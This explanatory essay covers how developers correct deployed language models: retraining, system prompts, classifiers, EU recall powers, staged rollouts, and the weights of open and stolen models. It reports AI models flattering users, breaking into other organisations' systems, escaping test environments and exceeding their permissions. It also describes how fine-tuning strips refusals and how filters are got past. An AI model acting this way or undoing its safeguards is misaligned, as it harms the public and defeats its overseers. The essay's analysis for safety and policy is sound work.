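SOHO's engineers could correct the wrong setting on gyro B because they knew where it was, what it did, and what its value should be. Nobody can correct a language model this way, because nobody can reliably identify the weights that make it flatter people or help with a cyberattack. A developer can instead train the model further, change its instructions or add a filter, but then has to measure the effect.

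Developers can train the model further by showing it new examples or grading its replies with new reward signals. This adjusts a great many weights slightly and can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. An update to GPT-4o was meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, but as a side effect it made the model flatter users.

Training can also hide an ability without removing it. O'Brien and colleagues list the removal of dangerous capabilities among their corrections, but they note that the usual method, which trains a model on human ratings of its replies, only steers it away from dangerous outputs. Machine unlearning goes further and tries to make a model lose particular knowledge, but its results have been poor when someone trains the model again. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025)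 found that they could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of further training, each a small round of adjustments, so the knowledge was probably never removed.

Outsiders can't undo a fix to a hosted model by training it further unless the provider lets customers train their own variants, a feature that O'Brien and colleagues suggest the provider should be ready to withdraw. But the provider can undo a fix itself, because it keeps training its own models. Earlier training had kept GPT-4o's sycophancy down, but an update with other aims let it rise again, and OpenAI had no check for sycophancy. A corrected number in a spacecraft's memory stays correct until somebody overwrites it, whereas a model's developer has to repeat its old checks after every round of training.

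**Changed instructions.** A provider usually places a text called the system prompt in front of every conversation, telling the model how to behave. Editing it is quick, so OpenAI did this first, late on the Sunday night. The company said only that the edit would reduce much of the harm, and it began the rollback the next day. Editing the prompt doesn't change the weights or the habits that training put into them. A computer programmed to close a valve above a certain pressure will do so every time, but an instruction not to flatter the user only makes flattery less likely, and the provider has to test the model to find out by how much.

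A classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests or replies and blocks any that look dangerous. Anthropic added one to bring back Fable 5. The company worked with the government to train it to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and users get a notice whenever it blocks a request.

Anthropic's figure of more than 99% blocked covers one known technique, and people can try to get past a filter more than once. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The real odds are probably lower. Anthropic says that whatever gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to spot and study such attempts.

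Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that they are still likely to catch a slightly disguised dangerous one. It had already made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it gives no rate for the extra coding requests that the new classifier blocks. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* offers a rough measure of the effect. On Mercor's own software engineering test, the restored model solved 54.8% of the tasks, about 10 points fewer than in June. Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over blocked requests, solved 45.3%, so Fable 5 lost about half of its lead. Its results on professional-services tasks hardly changed, which fits Mercor's explanation that the classifier caused the drop, but this is one vendor's benchmark.

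Anthropic has also loosened a classifier after launch. It released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that the model could give serious help to someone developing a biological weapon. Staff then spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what the classifier should allow, with advice from experts, and retraining it on new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's own tests. Waiting for the better classifier would have delayed the public release by weeks or months. Starting strict and loosening later is attractive because early mistakes mostly inconvenience people rather than endanger them.

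A bad classifier doesn't cut the provider off from its model, and engineers can remove it as easily as they added it. Spacecraft engineers rarely have that freedom, because an update can destroy the craft. Users do look for ways round a filter, though. Anthropic initially hid some of Fable 5's safeguards from users. Willison (2026) quotes its explanation that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust and take longer to build. On 11 June, two days after launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the hidden ones visible.

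A classifier also doesn't change the model's abilities. Mythos 5, for example, is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. The classifier protects the public only while every request has to pass through it, as on the provider's servers. Anyone else who has the weights can run the model without it.

### Recall under the EU's AI Act

Anthropic objected to the June order partly on procedural grounds. It said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI across its member states, includes a process of that general kind.

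*Article 93* of the EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Where "necessary and appropriate", the European Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a serious risk found by an official evaluation, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission's AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider.

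The EU AI Act distinguishes withdrawal, which stops an AI system from reaching new customers, from recall, which takes back or disables systems that customers already have. The provider of a hosted model can do both by cutting off access. The Commission can request either measure, and it can also fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

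As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used its power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself.

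On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems, a spokesman said that the European Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) described it as new for the Commission to raise this possibility publicly in connection with specific incidents. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covered these questions on 24 November, when they were still among the main enforcement stories.

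The European route is slower than the American one, which went from a reported warning to an order in about a day. It gives a provider more chance to respond, and Anthropic could have used it to raise its complaint about verbal evidence. A provider could probably also comply with a European request without cutting off users elsewhere, since the power concerns the EU's market and location is easier to check than nationality.

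Detection is a problem on both routes, and the Commission can't ask for a model's recall over an incident that nobody has noticed. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Lisbon that companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

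## Staged rollouts and usage restrictions

A developer that may be slow to notice a fault can at least limit how many people the fault reaches. In a staged rollout, the developer gives the model to a small group first and widens access as evidence comes in. A usage restriction limits who may use a model, for what, or with which tools, and it can stay in force long after the rollout ends.

### From the developer's own staff to the public

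A developer usually gives a frontier model, one at or near the limit of what current AI can do, to its own staff first, who use it to write code and run experiments. Outside testers get access at about the same time or soon after. The reporter Derek Johnson (2026) writes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has placed evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the access falls short of that phrase, partly because AI companies have intellectual property to hide. The developer may then admit partner organisations it has vetted. Next comes a share of the public, perhaps 1% of accounts or only paying customers, and finally everyone.

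Internal use is a form of deployment. Staff give the model real work on the company's own servers, sometimes with more access and fewer filters than any customer will get, so having few users doesn't make the possible damage small. A model can also do harm outside the company before any customer uses it. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants the law to require a risk assessment when a company starts training a new frontier model and again when it starts using one internally.

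Developers don't always take the stages in order. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on the same day. The public got only Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, so public use could not show how the model behaves with fewer safeguards.

### How many uses it takes to see a rare fault

Suppose a fault strikes once in N uses on average, and each use is independent of the others. A single use goes well with probability 1 − 1/N, and n uses in a row all go well with probability (1 − 1/N)^n. The chance of seeing the fault at least once in n uses is therefore

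1 − (1 − 1/N)^n.

For a fault that strikes once in a million uses, the chances are:

| Uses | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |

A fault that occurs once in a million uses will probably not appear in a trial of 100,000 uses. Once people use the model a billion times a day, the fault will occur about 1,000 times a day.

The same arithmetic limits what a trial with no failures can show. After three million uses without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in a million, which still allows for nearly 1,000 failures a day at a full scale of a billion daily uses. Ruling out a fault that would occur once a day, with the same confidence, would take three billion uses without a failure, or three days at full scale.

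Somebody also has to recognise each case of a fault. If a fault occurs once in a million uses, and users and staff report only one case in a hundred, a trial with 1% of a billion daily uses has about a 10% chance of producing a report on any given day. It would take a month to have a 95% chance of at least one report, and by then the fault would have occurred about 300 times. Sometimes the trial users like the fault, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery, and then a larger trial only produces more approval.

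### Forecasting a fault before anyone sees it

A developer using this formula learns nothing about a fault until it happens. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to get an earlier warning. A model's replies vary, so a prompt it nearly always refuses may still succeed once in 10,000 attempts. They call that chance the prompt's elicitation probability. A developer can measure it for each test prompt even if the model never misbehaves during the test.

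Most of the danger at scale comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. The researchers convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. The highest score among n prompts rises roughly linearly with log n, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to a much larger number of prompts.

In the main experiment, an AI model wrote 100,000 prompts asking how to make each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. The researchers used test sets of only 100 to 1,000 prompts to estimate the score of the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the estimate with the true value. The estimate was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they predicted 90,000 prompts from 900. The average error was still 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large.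 A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4. Its estimates were also too low 72% of the time, against 34% for the new method. Low estimates are the dangerous kind because they make a model look safer than it is.

They also forecast the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds when each prompt has its own probability, instead of assuming, as the formula above does, that every use carries the same risk. The chance could be high even when no single prompt was likely to work. In another test they gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions for jobs in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in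 the small test had made a bad answer more likely than a good one.

The method is promising but has so far been tested only under favourable conditions. Jones and colleagues drew the small test and the large simulated deployment from the same pool of prompts, whereas real users change what they ask, and attackers adjust to the model's replies. They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while a deployed model receives billions of requests a day. In most experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings of the same information. When they sampled whole replies, on a smaller scale, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

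A developer also has to know which behaviour to measure. That is not a problem for a known danger such as chemical weapons. Jones and colleagues suggest refitting the line during deployment to estimate how much longer the deployment can safely continue. This would suit a staged rollout, since each stage adds prompts from real users.

### Faults that a small stage cannot show

Some faults appear only after long use. A model that remembers earlier conversations may go wrong only after months of them, and an agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, may go wrong only in the fourth week of a task. Adding users to a short trial can help expose rare faults, but a two-week trial can't reveal a fault that appears in the fourth week, however many users take part. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) names memory, long tasks and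 swarms of agents as problems that short tests tend to miss, and suggests that testing periods should lengthen as models improve.

Swarms are also hard to test because some faults may arise only when hundreds of copies exchange messages, and even a million separate conversations would not test for them. The formula's n counts only the uses in which a given fault could have occurred, which may be far fewer than the total.

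The same goes for unusual groups of users. A developer's staff are mostly healthy adults who know what a language model is, and its vetted partners are mostly professionals. Testing with either group can't show how a model treats a frightened 14-year-old or someone in a psychotic episode. A random 1% of the public provides much better evidence than 1% made up of volunteers, though a small group may still include too few cases to reveal a pattern.

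Skilled attackers may not be among the early users in a staged rollout, and those who are have a reason to keep a method secret until the model reaches everybody. Developers therefore try to recruit people who will attack the model and report what they find. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July 2026, it launched a programme for security researchers to report ways round the model's cyber safeguards. It also said it would give the US government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could attack both before release (Anthropic). Paid and official testers don't have a criminal's motives, but in a week they can give a developer more evidence about attacks than a million ordinary users.

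### Restricting a model by user and by use

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first considered its Mythos-class models too dangerous for the public because they were so good at finding weaknesses in software. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, and later Mythos 5, only to vetted partners. In September 2026 OpenAI restricted only some features of a model, reserving the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra for a small group of selected testers, as Axios reported at the time.

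Vetted access lets defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool, and a provider can easily keep track of a short list of known organisations. But partners who have signed an agreement and want to keep their access behave better than strangers, so months without trouble among them are only weak evidence that a public release would be safe.

Usage restrictions are harder to get right. Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's safeguards from users, including a limit on AI development that it mentioned in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document. When the system detected a request related to cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, it weakened the reply without telling the user. By contrast, it visibly sent requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less powerful model. Anthropic expected the hidden limit to affect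 about 0.03% of traffic, which would be 300,000 requests a day for a service that receives a billion.

Researchers objected within hours. Anthropic made the limit visible but kept it, to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. Of the critics Goldman quotes, Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, makes the most telling point about staged rollouts. He pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for AI research while weakening it for others, so the frontier would advance anyway. If the danger is that AI speeds up AI development, a restriction that exempts the developer leaves out one of the users who matter most.

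Hiding a usage restriction from users makes a staged rollout less useful as a test. A user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is bad at the task or has been restricted, so they can't report a request that was wrongly blocked.

### Holding models back in autumn 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). KTVU attributes the decision to company researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. The first stage worked as it should here, because staff found a fault and the company stopped before any customer depended on the model. However, a decision not to release a model doesn't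 by itself end its use inside the company.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but argued for slowing it down. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that block misuse, which it had found inadequate for more capable models. It had also delayed full internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. The six weeks mentioned in several headlines, including Johnson's, refer to Anthropic's separate decision to move the first phase of training for its next model from November to January. The pause in releases has no fixed end, as Scripps News reported.

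Anthropic wants to use the training delay, which isn't a rollout stage, to protect its weights against theft and improve the model's behaviour, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to such work. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if progress by January was poor. Smaller research projects continue, and he expects them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to a footnote quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

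Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. During the wait, it may use the model for safety and security research once it has judged the model safe to use internally. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, with an option for regulators to extend the wait, and admits that 14 is much less. If safety staff ran 100,000 tests a day, they would have about a 75% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million fault in 14 days and better than 99% in 60. In 14 days, they would still miss most faults that take a month to develop.

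The post by annawang proposes a stricter version. A developer would file a short fingerprint of the exact weights with an auditor, and could use those weights only for safety testing during a fixed waiting period. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, and the fingerprint would let an outsider check when it began. The proposal includes an emergency exception, because a developer might need to deploy a newly patched model immediately to counter one that is already doing harm. A mandatory wait slows down good changes as well as bad ones, and without the exception it would add to the correction time.

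Anthropic's version has no comparable outside check, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, because nobody outside the company saw the original November date and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. Its share prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 still came out on 9 November. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Two weeks of testing can't settle this dispute about how long alignment research will take.

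### Whether staging changes the risk or only postpones it

A whole spacecraft leaves the ground at once, along with any flaw in it, so a single launch can't be gradual like a model's rollout. A series of missions can have some of the same effect. NASA launched Mariner 3 towards Mars in November 1964 and lost it because the cover that protected it during launch didn't come off. Engineers built a new cover in about three weeks, and Mariner 4 reached Mars and sent back the first close-up pictures. Before landing anyone on the Moon, NASA sent Apollo 8 around it, tested the lander near Earth on Apollo 9, and flew Apollo 10's lander down to about 15 kilometres above the surface. Each flight risked a whole craft, and its lessons could help only later flights, whereas a model's developer can run a trial on a few users and correct the same model before the rest get it.

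Staging reduces the harm from flaws that the trial reveals, because fewer people are using the model while the developer corrects it. It only postpones the harm from flaws that the trial misses, since these are in the weights from the beginning and reach everybody if the model does. If the one-in-a-million fault from the earlier example took five days to correct, roughly what GPT-4o needed, a full release at a billion uses a day would produce about 5,000 cases in that time and a 1% release about 50. If a trial has an even chance of revealing the fault, the expected number is about 2,500. With a 90% chance, it is still about 550, nearly all of it from the 10% chance that the trial misses the fault.

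The benefit of a staged rollout depends much more on how many faults the trial can reveal than on how small the first group is. It also requires somebody to act on the result. A developer that has already announced a release date may read an ambiguous trial as a good one. thezvi similarly complains that the large companies already run safety tests before release, but that a bad result doesn't necessarily stop the release. Retraining the model between stages to patch faults also makes some of the earlier evidence out of date.

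Staging helps much less when a single case is intolerable. If one use in a million could help someone start an epidemic, the first case would be as bad in a trial as after full release. The developer would have to act before that case occurred, relying on near misses, attacks by friendly testers, or forecasts like those Jones and colleagues made.

Delaying a release can be useful in itself because it gives people time to prepare. Defenders with early access to Mythos, for example, could repair software that attackers would otherwise have exploited. But Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches. He also says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a delay by one of them protects the public only until a competitor releases something similar.

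OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, which let it decide when to publish each version but not take back a version once its weights were public. In February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August. Two Brown University graduates also published their own replica of the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, in August. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay gave researchers nine months to study how well people and software could detect the model's text.

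## Released and stolen weights

OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in about a day because every copy ran on servers it controlled. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update, but nobody has a reliable way to stop people using and sharing copies of gpt-oss.

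A developer can publish a hosted model's weights at any time but can't make them private again afterwards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call release "one-directional" for this reason in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its models, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem.

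### The five steps on someone else's computer

Once a model's weights are released or stolen, the developer can no longer monitor other people's copies for abuse or trace a harmful output to the person who asked for it. But outside researchers who have the weights can examine them directly and attack the model with the same tools a criminal would have, so they may find flaws that the developer missed. The developer could therefore learn about a flaw without knowing whether anyone is exploiting it.

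Once a model has been downloaded, thousands of firms and individuals decide separately how to respond to a problem with it, whereas a few staff at one company decided what to do when GPT-4o began flattering people. Some of those with copies may want the model because of the behaviour the developer regrets.

The third step, reaching the system, fails completely because a downloaded model is a file that runs without any connection to its developer. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues), as quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), states that nobody can carry out "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) repeats the point about recall, according to a summary in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As. IISD, a policy institute, reports that the 2026 edition also found misuse harder to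 prevent and trace when the weights are open.

The developer can still publish a better model, but this only helps people who switch to it. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular open model ends up in many products at once, and that a fix reaches each product only if its maker adopts it. People who hold the weights can also patch their own copies without waiting for the developer, which customers of a hosted model can't do. They can also make their copies less safe by accident, because further training on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's safety training.

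Someone can still repair the harm to a victim if they know who the victim is. *Deployment corrections* proposes that the developer of a hosted model notify its customers, but the developer of a downloaded model has no customer list.

A developer can't reach a downloaded model, just as operators can't reach a spacecraft that has lost contact, but copies of the model go on working for whoever holds them. When Viking 1 stopped transmitting in November 1982, the loss was the data it would have sent, and it harmed nobody afterward. Some spacecraft have done harm, such as the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. SOHO's operators regained contact after its orbit brought sunlight back to its panels, but a downloaded file will never reconnect to its developer. Most users may switch to a better model, but copies of the old one remain, and someone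 who wants its faults has no reason to upgrade.

### Why built-in refusals come off

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it processes trillions of words and word fragments. Its developer then trains it, much more briefly, to refuse dangerous requests. This later training hides knowledge more than it removes it, so anyone who has the weights can undo it with further training.

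Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open language models exist in versions trained specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them laborious.

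Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive later changes to the weights, an approach called tamper-resistant training. One method, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous material. The inventors of such methods often report that the safeguards withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attacked them, even the best lasted only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Methods that last longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

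These claims are also hard to compare, because each team chooses its own attacks and measurements. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis and introduces a common test, with results for nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models.

Few developers report using these methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of the ten most downloaded model families of 2025, counting only one per organisation. None of the documentation mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing how the model behaves after deliberate retraining. Some developers may do more than they publish.

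### Leaving the knowledge out

If later training can't hide knowledge for long, a developer could try to stop the model from acquiring it. *Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough public test of this idea. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some on text that included material about dangerous biology and some on text filtered to remove it. The filter searched every document for listed keywords, and about 92% passed with no further check. In one version, a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

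The researchers tested the models on fairly harmless facts that stand in for knowledge of biological weapons. On the original four-choice test, a model could score 46% just by picking the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, they had the models judge each answer separately. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and on general subjects they did as well as the unfiltered one.

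The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), more than ten times as much as models protected only by later training. Even training on unrelated, harmless text quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those later protections, but it taught the filtered models nothing about biological weapons. This makes sense if an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject but only has to uncover what an ordinary model already knows.

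How much protection 10,000 fine-tuning steps provide depends on the attacker. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that someone able to run a hundred steps could probably run several thousand at little extra cost. It suggests that getting good training text would be harder. The dataset used in its test cost more than $200,000 to make, and accurate material on real weapons would presumably be harder to assemble.

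A clearer weakness of filtering is that the filtered models answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. This matters most if the model can search the web, though the researchers point out that a person could usually run the search without the model, so the model may add little.

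Filtering also seems to work on facts but not on attitudes. Other teams that removed toxic text from the training data found that their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. Some knowledge is also impractical to leave out. For example, defenders and attackers need much the same understanding of software weaknesses, and Casper and colleagues list filtering such closely linked abilities as an open problem. The experiment itself covered one subject and used small models that were weaker than other open models of their size.

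For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and cut several biology datasets to about half, yet the model was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a hosted model whose data OpenAI hadn't cut in this way. The remaining half was probably still enough to learn the subject from, whereas *Deep Ignorance* erred on the side of removing too much.

### Testing the worst version anyone could make

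Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers first trained away the model's refusals, after which it refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its other abilities. They then trained it to do as well as possible at biology and at hacking exercises.

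On one biology test, the version of the model meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After extra training, the same model beat the human experts. A developer that tested only the release version would have missed this ability.

The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It did worse overall than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and beat it on only one of the company's biology tests, by a single point. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a rival open model that could also browse the web. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in biology, chemistry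 or hacking, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and the company published the weights.

This is good evidence about what an attacker could have done with gpt-oss in 2025, because OpenAI used training tools that very few attackers could match. It is weaker evidence about later years, because the published copies will still be available when better methods are developed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists this kind of worst-case testing as a priority for open-weight models.

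### The case for release

OpenAI's decision also relied on the argument that a release should be judged by how much risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The researchers had not retrained those models to bring out their most harmful capabilities, so the comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's advance over them.

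I think the argument is sound for a single release, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small steps could add up to a dangerous ability without any single step adding much. A developer therefore also needs an absolute limit, and OpenAI's High threshold served as one. For the comparison with o3, Wallace and colleagues used a version with its refusals removed, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the hosted model or splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. If o3's safeguards stop some of these attempts, publishing a model slightly weaker than o3 adds more risk than the scores suggest.

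Releasing a model's weights has considerable benefits. Some research on why models behave as they do requires the weights, and Casper and colleagues mention that independent researchers could study a model close to the frontier only because DeepSeek had published R1. Users can also keep confidential data on their own machines or adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. According to Tse and colleagues, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* accepts that such benefits may outweigh the added risk.

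Open weights also protect users from losing a model when a company or government withdraws it. The best example so far of such a withdrawal is the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026. *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (am.ee, 2026) reports that sessions in progress ended with an error and software that called the model stopped working. Kanishka Narayan, the UK minister for AI and online safety, said the episode raised the issue of technological sovereignty. If Fable 5 had been open-weight, a British hospital that had already downloaded it could have kept using it despite any order to Anthropic.

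The protection has limits. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run, so many users would rent them from a hosting company, and a government can order that company to stop too. In June, most of Anthropic's customers could switch to its older models, so the suspension was more of an inconvenience than a disaster. An order covering every American model would be much worse, and a downloaded model a few months behind the best would then be a valuable backup.

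The suspension also shows that withdrawing a model achieves less when comparable models remain available. Anthropic said that other models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could match Fable 5's disputed results, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). Kimi K2.7 belongs to a family of open-weight models. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have switched to a model that the US government had no way of suspending, at least for the narrow technique that started the dispute.

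### How long withholding weights helps

A developer that keeps its weights private can delay the spread of a dangerous ability only until somebody publishes a model that has it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a score that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

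The gap is longer for hacking, where it may matter most. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the best open model on its index of cyber abilities, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

These figures measure how long ago the leading models were at the level open models have reached now, not how long open models will take to reach the leaders' current level. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on yaroslavvb's index and Claude Fable 5 scored 60, and nobody could know when an open model would close that gap. The real gap may also be wider than the scores indicate if developers train open models with public benchmarks in mind.

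If downloadable models keep trailing hosted ones by the same amount in hacking ability, an ability that first appears in a hosted model in January will be available to download by about July or August. Six months helps defenders who know what to repair and start at once, but is much less help to a hospital that replaces its software every ten years.

The value of withholding weights also depends on who withholds them. Open models lag behind the best private ones because the leading companies don't publish their weights, so if one of them released its best model, the gap would close immediately. A developer whose model is already four months behind protects people much less by withholding it, since several others may be about to publish something similar. OpenAI was closer to this second position with gpt-oss, which was weaker than its hosted models.

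### Stolen weights

When a model's weights are stolen, the result can be much the same as if the developer had published them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody posted a link to the files on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the files kept circulating and people were soon running the model on their laptops.

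A theft is worse than a deliberate release in some ways. Someone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would escape the provider's filters and in effect have Mythos 5 with even fewer safeguards. A developer that never meant to publish the weights may not have filtered the training data or tested what an attacker could turn the model into. The stolen model may also be the best in the world, and in that case the thief wouldn't have to wait out the four-month lag. The developer may not learn of the theft, because a spy service that copies weights has good reason to keep quiet.

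If a thief keeps the only stolen copy of a model's weights, fewer people have the model than after a public release, though those people may be more dangerous. If the stolen weights become public, reputable companies will probably avoid them for legal reasons, which limits their use somewhat.

Theft threatens every remedy available for a hosted model, because they all depend on the provider holding the only copies of the weights. Anthropic's decision to move technical staff to protecting its weights is partly a way to preserve its ability to correct its models later.

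### Partial remedies

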